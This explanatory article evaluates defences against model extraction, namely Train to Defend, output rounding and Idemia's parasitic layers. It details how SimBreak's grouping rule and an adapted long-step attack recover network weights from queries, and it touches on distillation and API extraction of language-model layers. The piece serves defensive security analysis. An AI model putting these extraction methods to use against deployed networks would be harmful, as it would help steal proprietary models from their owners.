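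### How the attack was sorting its observations

If the units rarely switched together, the attack must have failed for another reason. The attack groups its observations until it has one group for each unit. Kurian and Aysu had already noticed that it kept finding too few groups in the protected networks, which they took to mean that some units shared a signature.

Wu and colleagues traced the problem to the 2020 grouping rule, which links two observations when enough of their weights agree up to a common factor. With 784 inputs, only ten weights have to agree, including the one that sets the scale, and the other 774 can differ by any amount. A single false link can merge two groups.

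Wu and colleagues found no false links in ordinary networks, but they found between 83 and 50,074 in four protected networks with two hidden layers. These links merged all the first-layer units into one group.

The penalty may achieve this mainly through weights that the network doesn't use. Many pixels at the edge of MNIST images are always black, so their weights don't affect the ordinary loss and only the penalty acts on them. This would explain why λ between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup> was enough for the digit classifiers, while the networks trained on random data needed 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup>. Neither paper tests this explanation.

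Wu and colleagues' replacement rule, SimBreak, compares all the weights that both observations contain, treating each observation's weights as a vector. It scales the second vector to fit the first as closely as possible, then divides the length of the remaining difference by the length of the first vector. The result is 0 if the vectors point in the same or opposite directions and 1 if they are perpendicular.

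Suppose one unit has the weights (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) and another has (1, 2, 3, 4, −5, 1). Four entries agree, which is enough in a layer this small for the old rule to treat the units as the same. The new rule gives a distance of about 0.99, so it keeps them apart.

SimBreak also applies the same factor to the biases. This separates units with parallel surfaces, such as 2x + y − 4 and 2x + y − 4.1, which have identical weights. If two units have the same weights and biases, the attacker can use one signature for both.

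The table shows the results for the six protected networks. Wu and colleagues counted false links only in the networks with two hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | False links, old rule | First-layer signatures, old rule | First-layer signatures, SimBreak | Critical points used | Largest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 units | 83 | 0% | 100% | 27 | 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 2 of 16 units | 337 | 0% | 100% | 52 | 7 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
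| 2 of 32 units | 12,338 | 0% | 100% | 97 | 8 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 2 of 64 units | 50,074 | 0% | 100% | 200 | 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 3 of 16 units | – | 0% | 100% | 50 | 7 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 8 of 16 units | – | 0% | 100% | 56 | 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |

The largest error, 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, is 2<sup>−22.27</sup> in Wu and colleagues' notation. SimBreak used only three or four critical points per unit. Kurian and Aysu had suggested that their defence makes critical points harder to find, but there is no sign of that in these numbers.

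Wu and colleagues recovered only the signatures of the first layer. An attacker would still have to find the signs, and Kurian and Aysu hoped that similar units would make this difficult too. In the example, finding them is still possible, because moving 1.1 to the right and 2 down leaves T's sum unchanged and raises P's by 0.2, which is a weak signal but easy to measure with 64-bit numbers. If the owner applied the penalty only to the first layer, the later layers are ordinary, and existing attacks should work on them as well as on any others. Both steps seem likely to succeed, but Wu and colleagues did not try them.

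### Rounding the outputs

Rounding is a simpler defence because the owner doesn't have to retrain or change the network. Noman and colleagues studied it in a course project at MIT. The network still computes with 64-bit numbers, but the server rounds each answer to a multiple of 2<sup>1−N</sup>, where N is the number of bits.

The 2020 attack was run on nine networks, three from each of three small architectures. It succeeded on eight at 64 bits and on none at 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. The attack relies on output differences of around 10<sup>−11</sup>, but at 32 bits the rounding step is already about 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

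Rounding the weights gave much less protection. The original attack still worked almost perfectly with 16-bit weights and failed only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights is still linear within each region, so the attacker can measure its slopes as before.

Noman and colleagues then adapted the attack to rounded outputs by taking longer steps. The attacker starts with a short step and repeatedly quadruples it until the outputs at its two ends differ by at least 64 rounding levels. An error of one level then changes the measured slope by at most 1/64 of its value. After each change, the attacker checks whether the output at the midpoint is roughly halfway between the outputs at the ends. If it isn't, the step has crossed a critical surface, and the attacker halves it.

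The attacker measures slopes this way at many points along random lines. The attacker then subtracts the slopes of neighbouring regions to get candidate signatures and groups them by direction.

For a slope of 1, the attacker's step has to be about 0.0005 long at 18 bits, 0.002 at 16 bits and 0.5 at 8 bits. Coarser rounding requires a longer step, which crosses a surface more often, and at some point the attacker can no longer find enough regions wide enough to contain the step.

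Noman and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the output. The table gives the number of successes for two architectures and the error for one larger network.

| Bits | 20-10-1 | 40-20-1 | 80-40-1, relative error | 80-40-1, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.12 | 7.7 million |
| 20 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.11 | 9.0 million |
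| 18 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.35 | 12.2 million |
| 16 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.68 | 31.5 million |
| 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.74 | 47.8 million |

Below 18 bits, more queries didn't help the attack, and neither did changing the number of search lines or the grouping threshold. Rounding to 16 bits changes the outputs by about five parts in a million on average, so owners could still get considerable protection with little loss of accuracy.

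The safe limit is unclear, however. Noman and colleagues put it at 18 bits in one place and 16 in another. In a single trial on a network with two hidden layers of 15 units, the adapted attack still worked at 8 bits, with an error of about 11%, and failed only at 4.

Their definition of success is also generous, because it includes copies with an error of 35% of the typical output, which are poor substitutes for the original. Even at 32 bits, the 80-40-1 copy was off by 12%, although the best copies of the smaller networks came within about 0.01%. Carlini and colleagues extracted a network of similar size from unrounded outputs with an error below 10<sup>−12</sup>, using about 92 queries per weight, compared with about 2,400 for the adapted attack.

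Longer steps help the attacker less when the whole network computes at low precision. Abad and colleagues tested them on networks with one hidden layer, using the true weights to check whether each step stayed within one region. All 14,400 steps they checked stayed within one region with 64-bit arithmetic, but about half of the accepted steps crossed a surface into another region with 32-bit arithmetic. For networks trained on digits, the typical error in a recovered signature and its bias at 32 bits was about 60 times as large with longer steps as with short, fixed ones.

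At 16-bit precision, only 1 to 2% of the attempted measurements were usable, and the recovered weights of trained networks pointed mostly in the wrong directions. Abad and colleagues' results therefore give owners more reason to trust low-precision arithmetic than rounding the final answer, at least until someone finds a better test for whether a step has left its region.

### Which of these failures would parasitic layers share?

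The 2020 attack would probably fail on a network with parasitic layers, although nobody has published a test of this. Such a failure would be little evidence that the layers are a good defence, since the attack also failed against Train to Defend and rounding until someone adjusted it.

When outputs are precise, parasitic layers would most resemble Train to Defend, because the attacker has to sort the artificial surfaces from the original ones. The attacker can still measure the slopes accurately, as in the networks that Wu and colleagues attacked, but needs a better rule for deciding which observations belong together.

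SimBreak's bias test would help when an inserted surface runs parallel to one of the victim's own. It would separate the two units, which the old rule would merge because it doesn't use biases.

The comparison is limited because Wu and colleagues sorted observations only from the first layer. Parasitic layers are deeper, where signatures are often incomplete, so observations could be harder to sort even with a good rule.

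If the server rounds its outputs, parasitic layers would also leave too little room for long steps, the problem that stopped Noman and colleagues at 16 bits. If a parasitic network adds 1,792 surfaces to 1,000 of the victim's along a search line, the average gap between surfaces becomes 2.8 times shorter. The owner could then round 2.8 times more finely, keeping about one and a half more bits, for the same protection. The gain would be smaller if many of the new kinks are too faint to disturb the measurement. An owner who can accept slightly less precise answers could get the same effect without parasitic layers by rounding more coarsely.

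### Is it enough to make theft more expensive?

Defenders can reasonably argue that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, because most security measures work by requiring more effort from attackers. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that their method does not improve "theoretical security" but say it makes the attacker's search harder in practice. Aysu also told NC State that people trying to get around security measures eventually succeed.

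By this standard, a defence should make every attacker do extra work. Train to Defend does poorly because anyone can now use the better matching rule that Wu and colleagues worked out. Rounding does better because the adapted attack, even where it works, takes millions of queries for a network with a few thousand weights. Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with query limits or checks for suspicious queries.

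Parasitic layers would also make more work for every attacker, who has to deal with the extra surfaces and the added depth. Kurian and Aysu's measurements on unprotected networks give a rough idea of how much. Recovering the first layer's signatures took about 22 minutes and 1.2 million queries with two hidden layers of 16 units, and about three hours and 5.7 million queries with eight such layers. The six additional layers made this step about nine times slower, but attack methods have improved since then.

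Train to Defend appeared at a conference in December 2025, and Wu and colleagues published SimBreak less than a year later. Defenders might also value that delay, since an owner might have replaced the network in the meantime. But SimBreak changes only how the attacker sorts the observations, so someone who had saved the measurements from a failed 48-hour attack could use it to sort them again and recover the first layer's signatures without sending another query, even if the original network was no longer online.

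## What does the protection cost, and for which models could it be worth it?

A defence that only delays thieves must add little overhead. Chabanne and colleagues call the overhead of parasitic layers small, because the owner trains them in advance and they then add only some extra computation each time the network runs. They give no figure for that computation, but it can be worked out from their design. It is negligible when the layers cover a few hundred outputs of a large network, but when they cover a whole layer of LeNet, it is several times the computation needed to run LeNet itself.

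### Counting the multiplications

A parasitic network on a 16-by-16 square has 300 filter weights. If its layers pad the edges with zeros, it uses every weight once at each of the 256 positions, for a total of 300 × 256 = 76,800 multiplications per image. The weights take up 1,200 bytes as 32-bit numbers, so storing 100 parasitic networks takes 120 kilobytes.

The usual modern form of LeNet-5 performs 416,520 multiplications, with 117,600 in the first convolutional layer, 240,000 in the second and 58,920 in the three fully connected layers. One parasitic network increases the total by 18%, and three increase it by 55%.

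Covering a whole layer takes much more computation. The parasitic layers need 300 multiplications for every number they pass on, whereas LeNet's first layer needs only 25 for each of its outputs, so parasitic layers on the entire first layer need twelve times as many multiplications as the layer itself. Chabanne and colleagues point out that these versions have no more parameters than the smaller ones, but the same filters have to slide over a larger square. The highest share of broken adversarial examples in their experiments came from covering the whole layer.

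The table extends the calculation to two larger image networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18, for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Network | Multiplications per image | Added by one parasitic network | Added by covering the whole first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.4 million | 18% | 339% |
| MobileNetV2 | 300 million | 0.03% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.8 billion | 0.004% | 13% |

Even 100 parasitic networks would add only 0.4% to ResNet-18, but small insertions give a large network less protection. One of ResNet-18's early layers has 200,704 outputs, and each unit in the next layer takes 576 of them as input. If the owner picks 256 outputs at random for a parasitic network, about half of the next layer's units receive none of them. All units in a channel share one filter, so an attacker can compute that filter from the units that the parasitic network doesn't affect.

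With ten parasitic networks, nearly every unit would receive altered inputs, but only about seven of its 576 inputs would be altered. The altered inputs would be at different positions in different units' windows, so the attacker could recover most of the weights from one unit and the rest from another. To disturb the whole filter, the owner would have to cover most of the layer. Covering all of it adds about 3% to ResNet-18's multiplications, which is still acceptable for many services.

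LeNet-5 doesn't have this weakness after its second convolutional layer, because the next layer is fully connected and all of its units depend on the altered outputs.

### Costs that the count leaves out

The number of multiplications is a poor predictor of delay on fast hardware. A graphics processor can perform 76,800 multiplications in well under a microsecond, but it typically needs a few microseconds to start each operation. The four parasitic layers have to run one after another, and selecting the 256 outputs, arranging them in a square and putting them back takes further operations. A server that processes many images together can spread the startup time over all of them, though this is harder if it swaps the parasitic networks between queries.

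Chabanne and colleagues report no running times. The nearest measurement comes from NeurObfuscator, whose identity layers slowed a single convolution by 39 to 89%.

The protection can also reduce accuracy, as it did in some of the LeNet experiments. The owner can only find out by testing each altered network. To be 95% confident that a parasitic network changes fewer than one prediction in 10,000, the owner has to run about 30,000 test images and find no changes. A server that inserts two parasitic networks from a stock of 100 can make 9,900 versions, and testing them all this way would take almost 300 million runs.

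Face recognition systems typically turn a photograph into a list of numbers and compare it with lists stored when people enrolled. If the parasitic layers change, new lists shift slightly relative to the stored ones, so the owner has to check that the usual threshold for a match still works.

Many networks on phones and other devices use quantisation, which means computing with coarse numbers, often of 8 bits, to save time and memory. Quantisation can erase the added kinks. If 8-bit values cover the range from 0 to 6, neighbouring values lie 0.024 apart. The inserted function u + 0.01·ReLU(u − 1), which has a kink at u = 1, then rounds back to u for every u up to about 2.2, so the kink disappears. Stronger disturbances survive, but rounding inside the network already makes slopes hard to measure, so the owner has less need of parasitic layers. Chabanne and colleagues expected their protection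 to remain relevant for quantised networks but left the question to later work.

Compilers, which prepare a network for a particular chip, are less of a threat. They usually merge batch normalisation into the preceding convolution, which saves time and leaves the outputs the same apart from rounding. They can't normally merge the parasitic convolutions, because a ReLU separates them. Tools that shrink a network by removing weights that barely affect its predictions could do more damage, since parasitic layers are designed to have little effect. No one appears to have published tests of parasitic layers with either kind of program.

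### Behind an interface or on a device

The idea comes from Idemia, a French company that makes biometric systems. Its biometrics business, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced in August that its face-recognition algorithm had achieved top results in a benchmark run by the US standards institute NIST. Such a company has good reason to protect its networks. In the thesis *Software protections for artificial neural networks*, Guiga lists phones, biometric recognition and medicine as settings where security matters, and warns that attackers who know a network could use adversarial examples to impersonate someone. Nothing in the papers or patent records indicates that Idemia uses parasitic layers in a product.

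Idemia also took part in PICTURE, a French research project on the security of neural networks embedded in devices. CEA-Leti's *PICTURE* lists the chip maker STMicroelectronics among the other partners and model extraction among the threats. The project worked mainly with 32-bit microcontrollers, according to *CE39*, a page of the French research funding agency ANR. An 18% increase in computation matters more on chips this small than on a server.

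In the patent applications, the user's device builds and runs the protected network. An attacker who owns the device faces no query limit. The score-based attack on LeNet-5's convolutional layers takes 164 million queries, which a device answering 100 per second would complete in 19 days. But the attacker can also measure the chip's power use or try to copy the model file, and Guiga's thesis acknowledges that fixed parasitic layers do not stop attacks that use power or electromagnetic measurements.

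Parasitic layers therefore make sense on a device only if something else protects the file and the hardware. Many phones have a trusted execution environment, a separate part of the system that other software can't read. Justia's *Method used in a mobile equipment with a trusted execution environment*, a patent on face authentication, notes that programs in this environment can sometimes use only one processor core and often have less memory, so extra layers would take longer to run there.

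The layers may also make no difference on a device that reveals very little, for instance if an observer sees only whether a gate opens and the layers never change that decision.

Parasitic layers are best suited to a ReLU network on a server that has to return precise scores, for instance because customers use them in further calculations. The owner can't round these scores much, and the attacker has no access to the hardware. Ideally, the network is also large enough that the extra computation doesn't matter, and the owner replaces it often enough that delaying extraction is useful. Few models meet all these conditions, and customers would have to accept scores that the parasitic layers have slightly altered.

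### Idemia's patent applications

Idemia filed a French patent application for the method on 18 May 2020, about ten weeks before the preprint appeared, and filed the corresponding US application, 17/999,155, in November 2022. According to Prosecution Insights, a private website that reproduces the US Patent Office's letters, an examiner first rejected the US application in August 2025. Idemia amended the claims, and the Office mailed a final rejection on 16 January 2026.

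The examiner found that an earlier US patent by Weinberger, number 11,227,187, already described most of what Idemia claimed, including choosing the inserted network from a set. The examiner considered the remaining claims, such as using ReLUs and 5-by-5 filters, obvious given another document. Claim 1 covers inserting any convolutional network that approximates an identity, and none of the claims, as the examiner describes them, mentions the random offset or the limits on the biases. The rejection therefore doesn't settle whether the noisy identity was new.

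After a final rejection, an applicant can still appeal or pay for further examination, but Idemia had to reply by 16 July 2026. Prosecution Insights showed no reply on 29 May, and Patent Leaderboard's *Herve Chabanne* page lists none of his US patents after August 2025. Without an official record from after July, it is unclear whether the application is still pending.

In December 2025, a different examiner rejected all 13 claims in Idemia's US application for the autoencoder version, 18/178,576, according to Prosecution Insights. The rejection relied mainly on combining the inventors' own 2020 preprint with a paper on autoencoders. US law gives inventors one year to file after publishing, but the earliest filing behind this application was made in France in March 2022, more than a year after the preprint. The European Patent Office also lists the preprint in its search report. The US rejection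 was not final, and the file showed no reply by 19 April 2026.

These records show no US patent on either version. Idemia's French applications are separate and may have had a different outcome.

### What else an owner can do

Owners have other ways to protect a network, and most of them address different kinds of theft. The table compares them with parasitic layers.

| Measure | Weight extraction by queries | Imitation by training on outputs | Copying the file | Side channels |
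|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query limits and monitoring | slows it | slows it | no effect | no effect |
| Coarser outputs | can stop known attacks | little effect | no effect | no effect |
| Watermark | may help prove theft | sometimes helps prove theft | may help prove theft | may help prove theft |
| Trusted execution environment | no effect | no effect | hinders it | depends on the chip |
| Masking | no effect | no effect | no effect | hinders power analysis |
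| Parasitic layers | probably slow it | hardly any effect | no effect | only if they change at every run |

**Query limits** work well against weight extraction because extraction takes so many queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the 164 million needed for LeNet-5's convolutional layers would take 449 years. At a tenth of a cent each, they would cost 164,000 dollars. But an attacker can get around the limit by using many accounts. With 24,000 accounts, about as many as Anthropic found in the distillation campaigns it reported in 2026, the same attack would take about a week.

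Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring among the defences a provider can use. Extraction should be easier to spot than imitation, since it requires many almost identical inputs that don't look like real images. Parasitic layers could make a query limit more effective. If extraction took ten times as many queries because of them, the attacker would need ten times as many accounts or ten times as long.

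Rounding the scores adds less overhead than adding layers and has stopped actual attacks, although attackers have adapted to finer rounding. Idemia has also patented a method, *Method of secure classification of input data by means of a convolutional neural network*, that replaces the list of scores with another list at a set distance from it, which the system can choose at random. If the system chooses a new list for every query, an attacker can average the answers, as with parasitic layers that change between queries. Neither rounding nor replacing the scores does much to prevent imitation, because slightly altered scores are still good data for training a copy.

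A watermark only helps to prove a theft afterwards, and a thief who has the file can make some kinds unreadable with dummy units.

An Idemia patent seems more relevant than parasitic layers for protecting a network from someone who has the file. The patent, granted in 2023 to Chabanne, Despiegel and Anouar Mellakh, describes a "white-box implementation" of a quantised network, according to Justia's *Patents Assigned to IDEMIA*. In cryptography, this is a program that hides its secret numbers even from someone who can inspect the code. It may keep a thief from reading the weights, but not necessarily from running the whole program elsewhere.

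Protection against side channels adds far more overhead than one small parasitic network. Masking splits each secret number into random parts, so that the number can't be inferred from the power a chip uses for any one part. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) describes a masked circuit that withstood basic attacks using millions of power measurements. Its chip area multiplied by its delay was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of the unprotected circuit. A software version, described in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, slowed networks by a factor of about 2 to 5.

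Whether a device needs this protection depends on its chip. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* that current physical side-channel attacks depend heavily on the platform. Parasitic layers that change at every run might add less overhead, but the evidence for them comes from simulations.

### Large language models

Parasitic layers are practically irrelevant to how people copy large language models today. The campaigns that Anthropic and US government agencies described in 2026 relied on distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Parasitic layers barely change those answers, so they should hardly hinder distillation. Zhao and colleagues cite research that used distillation to reach performance similar to GPT-3.5's with minimal resources.

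Extracting weights from a language model is also a different problem, because users send text and so can't change an input by a millionth, and because most of these models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. In 2024, Carlini and another group of colleagues computed the last layer of two older OpenAI models through the company's interface for less than 20 dollars. Their attack relied on this layer being linear and producing many more scores than it has inputs. It didn't use kinks, so parasitic layers earlier in the network would not have stopped it.
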